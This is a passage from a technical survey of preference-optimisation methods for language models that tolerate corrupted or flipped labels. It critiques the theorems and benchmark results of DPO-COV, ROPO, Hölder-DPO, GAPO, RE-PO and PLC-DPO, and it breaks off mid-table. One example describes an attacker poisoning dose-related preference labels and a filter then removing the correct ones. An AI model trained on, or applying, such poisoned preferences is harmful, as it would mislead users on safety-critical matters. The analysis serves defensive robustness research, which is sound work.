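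On clean data, the bound shrinks as 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors. Corruption adds a term proportional to √(‖ξ*‖₁/N), the square root of the average shift. This term vanishes only if the total corruption grows much more slowly than the dataset, for instance as log N. If a fixed share of labels is corrupted and the average size of their shifts stays the same, the total grows in proportion to N and the term stays constant. Zhou and colleagues' bound against an adversary has a similar constant term, of order √α.

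If 50 of every 1,000 labels are bad and each has a shift of size 6, the average shift is 0.3 and its square root is 0.55. For rewards between 0 and 2, 3 + e^R is about 10.4, so this term is at least 5.7 even if G is close to zero. The bound is therefore almost uninformative, since no two answers differ in reward by more than 2.

### In the theorem's range, every estimated shift is zero

The condition on λ has a consequence that is easy to miss. For any policy the theorem considers, m′ is the difference between two rewards in [0, R], so it cannot be below −R. A shift is non-zero only if m′ is below the cut-off log((1 − λ)/λ). Substituting the smallest permitted value, λ = σ(R), gives

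$$\log\frac{1-\sigma(R)}{\sigma(R)} = \log e^{-R} = -R,$$

and a larger λ lowers the cut-off further. No pair can fall below it, so every estimated shift is zero and the corrected loss is identical to the uncorrected one.

The theorem proves that DPO with pessimism and a length penalty tolerates some corruption because the rewards are bounded. The guarantee is exactly the same with the correction switched off, so the theorem does not show that the correction helps. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' result that an ordinary logistic fit has a guarantee against tampered labels without any new defence.

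The theorem of Bukharin and colleagues has the same limitation. It bounds the squared error in the estimated rewards by a multiple of (s + K)/N, where s is the number of corrupted pairs and K is the number of separate rewards to learn. It sets λ to 1/N in a loss that averages the fit over the N pairs but sums the penalty. After multiplying the loss by N, the penalty for each pair is 1 per unit of shift. A shift improves the fit by σ(−m − ξ) per unit, which is always less than 1, so all the estimated shifts are again zero.

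They state in the abstract that the method can identify the outliers if their number grows more slowly than the dataset. The theorem bounds the average squared error of the estimated shifts, but an estimate that flags nothing also satisfies that bound, because most of the true shifts are zero. In their language experiments, they used λ between 0.65 and 0.85 per pair, where the estimated shifts can be nonzero but the theorem does not apply.

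### Chat experiments

The developers of DPO-COV trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 7,000 preference pairs, once with the original labels and once after changing a random 25% of them. They also trained versions with only one component active. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, against a GPT-4 model from November 2023. *SP^2DPO* (2026) explains that this measure uses regression to estimate how often a model would win if both answers were equally long.

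| Method | λ | η | ω | Original labels | 25% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DPO-COV | 0.7 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 7.61% | 6.50% |
| Corruption only | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 7.04% | 6.80% |
| Pessimism only | 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 5.50% | 5.92% |
| Length penalty only | 1 | 0 | 0.0005 | 7.30% | 6.38% |
| DPO | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.29% | 6.03% |
| Before preference training | – | – | – | 4.92% | 4.92% |

The full method was best on the original labels, but the version with only the corruption component was best on the changed labels. Changing a quarter of the labels lowered DPO's result by just 0.26 points.

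These gaps are small for a benchmark of 805 prompts. At a win rate of about 6%, the standard error is roughly 0.9 points for one result and 1.2 points for the difference between two independent results. DPO's fall from 6.29% to 6.03% is equivalent to two prompts. The models answered the same prompts, which probably reduces the error in a difference, but that error would have to be about nine times smaller for this fall to reach two standard errors.

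Full DPO-COV's 1.3-point lead over DPO on the original labels is also only about one standard error. If all five trained models were equally good and their errors were independent, the best and worst would differ by about 2 points on average. The actual difference was 2.1 points on the original labels and 0.9 on the changed ones.

AlpacaEval provides a standard error with each win rate (*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, 2024), but the DPO-COV tables omit it. Variation between training runs and in the AI judge adds further uncertainty. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, repeated AlpacaEval 2 comparisons with one newer judge and found that 5.3% of verdicts flipped between identical runs, though most flips averaged out over the benchmark. The limited number of prompts was a larger problem, leaving about half of adjacent ranks statistically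 indistinguishable.

The pattern of results also gives little reason to credit the correction. Its lead over DPO was almost the same on the original labels (0.75 points) as on the changed ones (0.77), though a method that counteracts wrong labels should help more when there are more of them. The version with only pessimism scored higher with a quarter of the labels changed than with the original labels, which is probably chance. The length penalty did not shorten answers much either. With the penalty alone, the average length was within 1% of DPO's on both sets of labels.

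The comparison does not isolate the components either, because λ is 0.7 in the full method and 0.1 in the version with only the correction. Pessimism was very weak in the full method, raising the coefficient on the preferred answer from 0.5 to 0.5005 at the start of training. The theorem covers λ = 0.7 only if R is at most 0.85, and the prescribed η for 7,000 pairs would then be at least 0.01, twenty times the value used.

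It is also unclear how often the cap changed anything. With β = 0.05, a margin of −0.85 means the log-ratio of the two answers' probabilities has moved by 17 against the label, and a margin of 2.2 means it has moved by 44 in the label's favour. The learning rate was low, so many pairs may have stayed between these points. For those pairs, λ = 0.7 is the same as DPO, and λ = 0.1 only scales every update down by a similar factor, which the AdamW optimiser largely cancels. Counting the pairs on each side of the cut-off would show whether the correction had a real effect on training.

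## ROPO: alternating training with the removal of suspect pairs

DPO-COV can limit a suspect pair's effect on the model, but it keeps the pair in the training data. ROPO, which Liang and colleagues released in 2024, alternates between training the model with a loss that tolerates wrong labels and removing the pairs whose labels conflict most with the model's predictions. Unlike rDPO, it needs no flip rate. It also needs no second model to check the labels, but the user has to choose how many pairs to remove.

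### One round of ROPO

With the default settings, a round has three steps:

1. Train the model on the current pairs with the tolerant loss.
2. Compute the loss of every pair and drop the 20% with the largest losses.
3. For each dropped pair, sample three new answers to its prompt from the current model. Match each new answer with each of the two original answers, always labelling the original as better. Of these six candidate pairs, add the one with the smallest loss to the dataset.

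The first two steps come from a single optimisation problem. Each pair gets a weight between 0 and 1, the weights must add up to 80% of the number of pairs, and the problem is to minimise the weighted loss over both the model and the weights. For any given model, moving weight from a high-loss pair to a low-loss one reduces the weighted loss, so the best weights are 1 for the pairs with the smallest losses and 0 for the others. *Robust Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this all-or-nothing choice by estimating the probability that each label is correct.

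Neither of these steps can raise the total loss, so the loss must eventually stop falling, whether or not the dropped labels were wrong. This convergence argument does not cover the third step, because each pair added there adds to the loss.

Liang and colleagues added the third step so that an important prompt, such as one about discrimination at work, would not disappear from the data because its one label was wrong. But the candidate with the smallest loss always contains whichever original answer the model favours, relative to the reference model. Dropped pairs are mostly those where this is the answer that the annotator rejected, so the replacement usually trains the model towards the rejected answer. That helps if the label was flipped but does harm if it was correct. The step also assumes that the original answers are better than the model's own, which is doubtful if the model is stronger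 than whatever wrote them.

### The tolerant loss

ROPO adds a second term to the DPO loss ℓ(m) = −log σ(m):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ROPO}} = \frac{4a}{(1+a)^2}\,\big[\,\ell(m) + a\,\sigma(-m)\,\big].$$

The added term, σ(−m), is the probability that the model assigns to the opposite label. The parameter a sets its importance, and the fraction in front only scales the loss. Differentiating gives the gradient weight

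$$\frac{4a}{(1+a)^2}\;\sigma(-m)\,\big[1 + a\,\sigma(m)\big].$$

In their main experiments, Liang and colleagues used a = 14. The weight then peaks at 1 when the margin is about −0.14, where the model rates the two responses almost equally. It falls to 0.39 at a margin of −3 and levels off at about 0.25 as the margin becomes more negative. For positive margins, it falls to 0.17 at a margin of 3 and then approaches zero. ROPO therefore learns most from pairs with margins near zero, whereas DPO learns most from pairs with negative margins, where the model's ranking contradicts the label.

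### Why flips leave the added term's minimiser in place

The added term has a useful symmetry, because σ(−m) and σ(m) always sum to 1. If a label flips with probability ε, the average of the term is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(m) \;=\; \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m).$$

This is the clean value multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. The same model therefore minimises both for any flip rate below one half, and training doesn't require knowing the rate. The DPO loss lacks this symmetry, and flipped labels shift the probability the model learns.

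The same term also turns soft preferences into all-or-nothing ones. Suppose a share q of the labels favours answer y₁, and the model prefers y₁ with probability p. The average of the term is then q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. This is linear in p, so it is lowest at p = 1 if q is above one half and at p = 0 if q is below. A 51% majority and a 99% majority both become certainty, and flips don't change this because they never turn a majority into a minority.

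Liang and colleagues kept some of the DPO loss partly to soften this, and they mention the risk of discriminating against minorities. Minimising the full loss for a single pair of answers shows how much softening remains at a = 14.

| True preference for y₁ | Flip rate | DPO | Added term alone | Full ROPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 60% | 100% | 88% |
| 90% | 0% | 90% | 100% | 99% |
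| 60% | 20% | 56% | 100% | 81% |
| 90% | 20% | 74% | 100% | 97% |

A 60–40 split of opinion still becomes 88–12. Flips also still move the result, though at 20% flips a strong preference remains strong.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study a family of losses with this symmetry in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. They prove that if a learned reward ranks all answers correctly, the policy that maximises it under the KL penalty has a higher true reward than the reference model. The policy can therefore improve despite exaggerated preferences, but the theorem does not show how close it comes to the best policy for the true reward.

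The ROPO paper also argues that flips which depend on the order of the two answers are equivalent to uniform flips at the average rate. This is true if the order is arbitrary. But one of the paper's examples is an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to that of an older model. This annotator mislabels every pair in which the older model did better and no others. The average error rate may be only 10%, but on those pairs it is 100%, and no symmetric loss can recover the correct preferences from them.

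### Telling flipped pairs from correct ones

Removal works only if flipped pairs have larger losses than correct ones before training has finished. Liang and colleagues prove a condition that guarantees this for each loss. For example, a dataset with 30% flips might contain two pairs, one labelled correctly and one flipped, whose better answers each have a 60% chance of being preferred. DPO's target probability for the better answer is then 54%, and the model must be within 4 percentage points of that target on both pairs before the flipped pair is sure to have the larger loss. For the added term, the target is 100%, and being within 50 points on both pairs is enough.

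The difference between the two conditions is smaller than the gap between 4 and 50 points suggests, because in this example both require the model to give the better answer a probability above 50%. For any given model, the DPO loss, the added term and their sum all rise as the margin falls, so they rank the pairs in the same order and would remove the same ones. The advantage must come from how the loss trains the model. Training towards a target of 100% keeps separating the two kinds of pair, while DPO's targets are close to one half, and it then puts growing weight on the flipped pairs.

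Liang and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with summaries. Of the 20% of pairs with the largest losses, about 60% had flipped labels after training with ROPO's loss, compared with 34% after training with DPO's. The overall flip rate was probably 20%, since at 40% a random selection would have contained more flipped labels than the 34% found with DPO's loss. In that case, removing 200 of 1,000 pairs would remove about 120 flipped labels and 80 unflipped ones, lowering the flip rate among the rest from 20% to about 10%. With DPO's loss, it would fall only to 16.5%. Some of the 80 unflipped labels may be mistakes by the original annotators.

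Liang and colleagues acknowledge that removing a fixed share of pairs is a weakness. They recommend removing 20% because they take the usual noise rate to be 20 to 30%, a range based mostly on disagreement. If only 5% of labels are wrong, removing 20% discards 150 correct pairs out of 1,000, even with a perfect ranking. If 40% are wrong, at least a quarter of the labels will be wrong after the removal.

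### Win rates with flipped labels

The main experiment used two base models and three datasets. On the two dialogue datasets, UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison, GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with those of text-davinci-003, a long-obsolete OpenAI model. On TL;DR, it compared their summaries with the ones annotators had preferred.

| Win rate at flip rate | DPO 0% | DPO 20% | DPO 40% | ROPO 0% | ROPO 20% | ROPO 40% |
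|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 69.8% | 68.3% | 65.8% | 75.4% | 76.3% | 74.0% |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% | 79.0% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5% | 56.2% | 54.0% | 68.9% | 69.4% | 66.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 51.1% | 46.1% | 44.7% | 55.9% | 54.4% | 54.5% |
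| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% | 78.8% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

When the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 40%, ROPO lost at most 3.4 points, while DPO lost up to 21.6. ROPO also beat rDPO in every column of the results table, even though rDPO's flip rate was tuned separately for each dataset and noise level.

ROPO's large lead on TL;DR without added flips is harder to interpret. Liang and colleagues take it as a sign that the original labels are noisy, but it could also arise because ROPO's loss strengthens preferences even on perfect data. The loss turns a 90% preference into 99%, which roughly doubles the margin and lets the policy move about as far from the reference model as halving β would. The researchers tried only β values of 0.1 and 0.5 and used 0.5 for summaries, so too strong a penalty may have limited DPO's performance.

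The difference in epochs explains some of ROPO's lead over DPO, but not all. On TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, Mistral-7B's DPO figure is from the first epoch and its ROPO figure from the third. After one epoch each, ROPO led by 68.8% to 56.8%.

The ablation, on Mistral-7B with UltraFeedback, adds the parts of ROPO one at a time.

| Win rate at flip rate | 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
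| Tolerant loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Loss and removal | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Loss, removal and replacement pairs | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

At 40% flips, the loss adds 3.7 points and removal adds another 1.7, so the table does not support Liang and colleagues' claim that removal is the most effective part. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a difference between two independent results is about 1.7 points, so the gain from removal could be due to chance. The replacement pairs helped most when no labels had been flipped, which suggests that they act as extra training data rather than as a defence against noise.

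Uniform flips are also the easiest kind of error for a filter to find, because they contradict what the model learns from the other pairs. In the ICML 2025 version, Liang and colleagues added four noise settings meant to be more realistic. They report that ROPO beat all the baselines in these settings too, and that its advantage grew with the noise rate.

### When the model is confidently wrong

A filter based on the model's own losses can reinforce the model's mistakes. In the earlier example, an attacker reverses 50 of the 60 labels on drug doses. If the model learns about doses mainly from those pairs, it learns the attacker's preferences. The ten unreversed labels then have the largest losses on the topic, and the filter removes them. The next round of training has no labels left to correct the error, even though the total loss has fallen, as the convergence argument guarantees.

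Removal can discard correct labels even without an attacker. Suppose longer answers are better in most of a dataset, but short ones are better for emergency instructions. A model that has learned to favour length will favour the worse answers to the emergency prompts, and removal may take out those correctly labelled pairs before the model has learned the exception. Since all margins start at zero, the model becomes confidently wrong about a label only by generalising from other pairs, so rare exceptions are most at risk.

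The experiments with uniform flips show no sign of such a spiral. On TL;DR with 20% flips, Llama-2-7B's win rate under ROPO rose from 58.4% after the first epoch to 78.0% after the third, while under DPO it fell from 42.4% to 39.2%. But losing a small topic would barely change an average win rate. In the tests by Bukharin and colleagues, filtering beat plain DPO on summaries but not on dialogue.

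In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on whether hard pairs are worth keeping. They defined difficulty by the gap between the two answers' ratings, not by the model's loss. When they trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from each of three difficulty levels, the hardest pairs gave the worst results. They then used DPO on only the easier pairs, followed by training the model to imitate the preferred answers from the 7,387 hardest pairs. This combination did better than DPO on three benchmarks.

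Discarding those pairs would therefore have wasted useful training data. However, imitation uses only the preferred answer and ignores the comparison, so the result shows that the preferred answers were good examples, not that the labels were right. Zhu and colleagues raise the related complaint that filters discard a whole pair when only some of its tokens cause the problem.

### Hölder-DPO: influence that falls to zero

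ROPO still gives a firmly disputed pair a weight of 0.25 if it escapes removal. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, argue that the weight should fall to zero, a property that statisticians call redescending. Their method, Hölder-DPO, replaces the DPO loss with

$$-(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(m)^{\gamma} + \gamma\,\sigma(m)^{1+\gamma},$$

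where γ is 2 by default and is unrelated to the clustering parameter of Im and Li. The gradient weight is γ(1 + γ)σ(m)^γ σ(−m)². The last column below returns to the example of 200 flipped pairs with margins of −3 and 800 correct ones with margins of 3.

| Gradient weight | m = −6 | m = −3 | m = 0 | m = 3 | Share from flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 83% |
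| ROPO, a = 14 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 37% |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 20% |

With γ = 1, this is the squared error of SquareχPO apart from a constant, although SquareχPO computes the margin differently.

The theorem concerns the influence function, which measures how fast the learned parameters move when a tiny share of flipped pairs enters clean data. As the correct model becomes more certain that a label is wrong, that label's influence falls to zero under Hölder-DPO. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that this does not happen under DPO, IPO, cDPO or rDPO. The result has little bearing on close comparisons. If the better answer wins only 60% of the time, the correct model gives a flipped label a probability of 40%, and the label keeps much of its influence.

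Hölder-DPO also estimates the share of wrong labels, as 1 − ξ, where

$$\xi = \frac{\operatorname{mean}(\sigma)\,\cdot\,\operatorname{mean}(\sigma^{\gamma})}{\operatorname{mean}(\sigma^{1+\gamma})}$$

and σ is the model's probability for each recorded label. If the model gives correct labels a probability of 1 and wrong ones a probability of 0, the answer is exact. The method therefore assumes that wrong labels look nearly impossible to the right model. Where preferences are close, they do not. If the model gives half of the labels a probability of 60% and the other half 99%, the formula reports 10% wrong labels even when there are none.

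The estimate also depends on γ. On film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, it was 24% for γ = 2 and 41% for γ = 6. At γ = 2, 93% of the flagged pairs had flipped labels, but these were only about 55% of all the flips. At γ = 6, precision fell to 83% and the share of flips found rose to about 86%. Choosing the best γ would require knowing the flip rate in advance.

On Anthropic's HH dialogues without added flips, the estimate was about 25%. Fujisawa and colleagues read the flagged examples and found that many involved harmful requests where both answers supplied the information. Neither answer in such a pair is good, so it is hard to call the label wrong. Even so, plain DPO trained on the data left after removing the flagged pairs had a higher win rate than Hölder-DPO trained on all of it.

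Like ROPO, Hölder-DPO flags the pairs with the lowest margins, so the same objection applies. When the model strongly favours the response that a correct label rejects, that label contributes almost no gradient to correct the model. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the majority view as the truth and the minority view as noise, and that this is inappropriate for matters of opinion.

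### GAPO: sensitivity instead of loss

A pair can have a low margin because its label is wrong or because the pair is hard, so *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses a signal other than the margin itself. Its method, GAPO, moves the model's parameters a short distance in the direction that most reduces the average margin of the current batch. GAPO then measures how far each pair's own margin falls, called the Anchor Gap, and gives pairs with a large gap a smaller weight. No pair leaves the dataset, so a misjudged pair can regain its weight later.

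Two propositions describe the gap in terms of a pair's gradient, its alignment with the batch and the local curvature. Neither guarantees robustness to noise or explains why a flipped label should produce a larger gap. One might expect a smaller gap, since a flipped pair's gradient should tend to oppose those of the rest of its batch.

In practice the link is weak. With 20% of labels flipped, 30.1% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth were flipped, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted fifth. ROPO's figure of about 60% is much higher, though it comes from a different model and dataset.

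When Cho, Kim and Kim introduced a systematic error by flipping labels according to answer length, GAPO was the most accurate of the methods they compared. Dr. DPO, a worst-case method, was less accurate than plain DPO at flip rates of 20% and above.

GAPO's gains may have little to do with noise, however. GAPO builds on SimPO, a DPO variant with no reference model. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B scored 35.7% with GAPO and 32.1% with SimPO. With 20% of labels flipped, the scores were 27.8% and 25.1%, so GAPO's lead shrank from 3.6 points to 2.7 instead of growing with the noise. Each training step also takes about twice as long as SimPO's.

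## RE-PO: estimating how far each annotator can be trusted

ROPO ranks labels only by how well the model fits them. Many datasets also record who gave each label, and an annotator who is often wrong on clear pairs is more likely to be wrong on the next one. RE-PO uses both the model's fit to each label and the reliability of the annotator who gave it. Cao and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2026. An earlier version of their paper called it Robust Preference Optimization.

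### Deriving the update

RE-PO assumes that annotator k reports the true preference with probability η_k, the annotator's reliability, and the opposite preference otherwise. (This η has nothing to do with the pessimism setting in DPO-COV.) Let p = σ(m) be the probability that the model gives to the recorded order of the two answers. The recorded label then has probability

$$p\,\eta_k + (1-p)(1-\eta_k).$$

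This is the exact noisy likelihood from the section on rDPO, except that each annotator has a separate, unknown flip rate of 1 − η_k. Luo and colleagues note that giving each annotator a weight like η_k goes back to Crowd-BT, a 2013 method for crowdsourced rankings. RE-PO replaces Crowd-BT's list of item scores with a language model.

The likelihood would be easy to maximise if we knew which labels were right. Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a standard method for problems with this kind of missing information. It alternates between estimating the missing information from the current model and refitting the model to those estimates.

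The expectation step uses Bayes' rule. A recorded label can arise because the true preference has that order and the annotator reported it correctly, or because the true preference has the opposite order and the annotator got it wrong. The probability that the label is right is the first case's share of the total:

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k + (1-p)(1-\eta_k)}.$$

If an annotator's reliability η_k is 0.8 and the model assigns the recorded order a probability p of 0.3, then w is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. If p is only 0.1, w is about 0.31. The log-odds of w equal the margin m plus the log-odds of η_k, so a label is more likely wrong than right when p is below 1 − η_k.

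The maximisation step holds w fixed and maximises the expected log-likelihood,

$$\sum_i \Big[w_i\log(p_i\,\eta_{k_i}) + (1-w_i)\log\big((1-p_i)(1-\eta_{k_i})\big)\Big].$$

The logarithms split this into one part that contains only the model and another that contains only the reliabilities. The first part gives a weighted DPO loss, wℓ(m) + (1 − w)ℓ(−m). Setting the derivative of the second part to zero shows that an annotator's new reliability is the average w of their labels. Suppose an annotator with reliability 0.8 gave four labels, to which the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. The values of w are 0.97, 0.97, 0.63 and 0.31, so the estimated reliability falls to 0.72.

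In practice, Cao and colleagues start every reliability at 0.9. For each small batch, they compute w, update the model once, and move the reliabilities a tenth of the way towards the batch average.

### How hard a distrusted label pushes

The gradient weight of the RE-PO loss simplifies to w − p. For the two labels above, the weights are 0.33 and 0.21, compared with 0.70 and 0.90 under DPO.

RE-PO reverses a label's effect only if its annotator's reliability falls below one half, although Cao and colleagues describe a small w as reversing the update, towards the true preference. When the reliability is above one half, w is always larger than p, so a pair still pushes the model towards its label, but more weakly. The model learns the opposite of a wrong label from other pairs that share its features, as it does with the exact noisy likelihood.

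At the start of DPO training, every margin is zero, so w equals the reliability and the loss is the same as cDPO's with a flip rate of 1 − η_k. In DPO, p depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point, not on how good that starting point was. Starting from a strong instruction-tuned model therefore can't help the first estimates, although Cao and colleagues argue that it does.

### Turning other losses into probabilities

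Bayes' rule needs a probability, which losses such as IPO's do not directly supply. Cao and colleagues give each order of the two answers a score of e^(−loss) and divide by the sum of both scores, which gives

$$p = \sigma\big(\text{loss of the opposite order} - \text{loss of the recorded order}\big).$$

For DPO the difference is ℓ(−m) − ℓ(m) = m, so the formula returns the Bradley-Terry probability. For IPO, with loss (m − ½)², the difference is 2m.

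The training step then uses −log p instead of the original loss. For IPO, this replaces a squared error, which is lowest at a margin of ½, with a logistic loss that keeps falling as the margin grows. In CPO, a variant that also trains the model to imitate preferred answers, the imitation term becomes a comparison between the two answers. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the new objective can differ from the old one. Any gain over ordinary IPO or CPO may therefore come partly from the change of loss.

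### The reliability theorem

Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliability converges to the true one from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that:

- the model already gives the true preference probabilities;
- an annotator's errors do not depend on the pair;
- the average runs over the whole population of labels, not a finite sample;
- the pairs are not all even splits.

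Under these conditions, the log-likelihood of an annotator's labels is a strictly concave function of η_k. Its only maximum is at the true reliability, and each EM update moves the estimate towards it.

For example, if the true preference favours the better answer with 90% probability in every pair, an annotator with reliability η picks that answer with probability 0.9η + 0.1(1 − η), or 0.1 + 0.8η. An annotator who picks it 74% of the time therefore has an estimated reliability of 0.8. With 100 labels, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.05. If the probability were only 60%, the standard error would be 0.25, so we would learn almost nothing about the annotator's reliability from 100 labels on such close pairs.

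The first assumption is the demanding one, because a developer who already had the true preferences would not need the labels. Errors in the model distort the reliability estimates. Suppose an annotator makes no mistakes on pairs whose true preference probability is 70%, but the model overconfidently predicts 95%. The best-fitting reliability is then 0.72, because the method counts ordinary Bradley-Terry variation as error.

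The controlled test used Qwen2.5-0.5B and pairs from UltraFeedback, and treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth. Cao and colleagues gave each simulated annotator a copy of the dataset and added random noise to it. With one annotator, the estimated reliability stayed close to the true value as noise increased. With two, the estimate stayed steady for the annotator without added noise and fell along with the other's true reliability. The noise did not depend on the pair, so the test did not show what happens when the theorem's second assumption fails.

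### Benchmark results

The main experiment trained two models on answers to UltraFeedback prompts and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Loss | Mistral-7B, standard | Mistral-7B, RE-PO | Llama-3-8B, standard | Llama-3-8B, RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 35.5% | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| IPO | 30.8% | 32.9% | 43.6% | 48.3% |
| SimPO | 28.3% | 30.4% | 44.5% | 46.9% |
| CPO | 26.3% | 27.6% | 35.9% | 40.1% |

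RE-PO improved all eight results, by 3.4 points on average. Its DPO version also beat rDPO (28.1% and 37.3%) and Hölder-DPO (30.1% and 39.3%). Plain label smoothing did better than RE-PO in two of the eight cases.

The 7-point gain for DPO on Mistral-7B is the largest, and it came from the most favourable settings. Cao and colleagues tried seven other combinations of starting reliability and update speed on the same benchmark, and those scored between 30.1% and 33.4%, or 1.6 to 4.9 points above DPO.

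These datasets do not record who gave each label, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as one annotator's work. The main results therefore test a single estimated flip rate for the whole dataset. To test RE-PO with real annotators, they used MultiPref, whose training data come from 227 people. RE-PO raised DPO's score from 28.8% to 31.8% with Mistral-7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% with Llama-3-8B, and the gains were similar with a second AI judge. There was no comparison run that gave all 227 people the same reliability, so it is unclear how much estimating each person's reliability separately contributed.

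Most of the estimated reliabilities on MultiPref were close to 1, with a tail of much lower values. When Cao and colleagues raised the starting value from 0.80 to 0.99, the main peak moved closer to 1. The theorem implies that the starting value should not matter, so either training ended before the estimates settled or the different weights had led the model to learn different preferences.

Outside results are less favourable. Cho and colleagues ran RE-PO on 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, and it won 49.2% of comparisons with DPO on average. Their β of 0.01 may have kept margins so close to zero that RE-PO did little more than smooth the labels.

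### Error, minority opinion or a wrong model

A label that conflicts with the model may be a mistake or an honest minority view, or the model may be wrong. The likelihood alone often cannot distinguish these cases. Luo and colleagues point out that, in this kind of model, reversing all the preferences and replacing every reliability η with 1 − η leaves the probability of the data exactly unchanged. Starting the reliabilities at 0.9 selects the version in which most annotators are right.

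RE-PO can therefore treat a minority's preferences as errors. Suppose 80% of annotators always prefer detailed answers and 20% always prefer brief ones. RE-PO's likelihood is highest when the model is certain that detailed answers are better, the majority has a reliability of 1 and the minority has a reliability of 0. The minority's votes then count as evidence for the answers they rejected, so the model is trained as if every annotator preferred detailed answers. If the two groups differ on only some kinds of pairs, the minority's estimated reliability falls less, but their labels still lose weight on every topic.

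More labels per annotator make the reliability estimate more precise but don't explain a low score. A careless annotator and one with unusual taste can have the same score. So can an annotator who has no preference and answers only because the task requires it, a case that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes. Asking the same person the same question twice would help, since someone with a settled taste should give the same answer again. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the mix of preferences among different kinds of annotator requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise comparisons.

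When several people label the same pairs, their votes give evidence of each person's reliability that does not depend on the language model. Suppose each pair has one right answer and three annotators make independent errors. If the first two agree on 74% of pairs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, their reliabilities must be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, assuming each is right more often than wrong. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply EM to such votes before training. For each true outcome (a win for either answer, or a tie), they estimate how often each annotator reports each outcome. They then drop the inferred ties and give more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. However, if all the annotators share a bias towards confident answers, their agreement makes them look reliable.

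Overlapping labels also leave the strength of a preference ambiguous. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that high agreement can mean either a large difference in reward or low noise.

Judging individual labels is harder still. Luo and colleagues prove that even if the true preferences are known, the chance of misjudging whether a single label was flipped is at least 10% for a pair with a 90% preference and at least 40% for a pair with a 60% preference, assuming that flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely beforehand. Identifying every flip in a dataset of N pairs requires margins that grow like log N. For 10,000 pairs, log N is about 9.2, and a margin of that size corresponds to a preference of 99.99%.

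### PLC-DPO: correct, flipped or tied

RE-PO has no category for a pair whose answers are equally good. PLC-DPO, which Cho and colleagues released in August 2026, adds one. It ignores who gave the label and works from the standardised margin z, which is the margin minus its running average, divided by its running standard deviation. The weights for "correct", "flipped" and "tied" are proportional to

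$$c_1 e^{z/\tau}, \qquad c_2 e^{-z/\tau}, \qquad c_3 e^{-|z|/\tau'},$$

where the c's are starting weights and τ and τ′ control how sharply the evidence counts. The loss mixes ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed and a term that pulls the margin towards zero. Training starts with plain DPO and brings in the correction gradually. Unlike RE-PO with a reliable annotator, PLC-DPO can push a pair against its own label.

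Subtracting the average margin is risky. If the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a margin of 2 has a z of −1, which counts as evidence of a flip even though the model gives the label a probability of 88%. Luo and colleagues' method also estimates a weight for each pair, but it rescales the margins without subtracting the average, so a negative value still means that the model disagrees with the label.

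Across the same 57 combinations, PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons with DPO trained on the same data, while rDPO won 55.5%. PLC-DPO averaged 74.3% on HH-Golden and 60.7% on UltraFeedback, but only about 50% on Nectar and ORPO-mix, whose labels are comparatively clean. When Cho and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in those two datasets, its win rates rose to 72.3% and 69.5%. DPO-COV's lead over DPO did not grow with noise in this way.

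The third category also seems useful. After Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of equally rated answers, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO rose from 58.3% to 68.5%, while RE-PO's rose from 46.8% to 51.6%.

### When the flips fall on hard pairs

To test whether PLC-DPO identifies the flipped labels, Cho and colleagues ranked pairs by their "flipped" weight and computed the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipped label ranks above a randomly chosen untouched one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking 0.5. With 20% of labels flipped at random, PLC-DPO scored 0.731.

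They also placed the flips on hard pairs, though they do not explain how they chose them.

| Share of labels flipped | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
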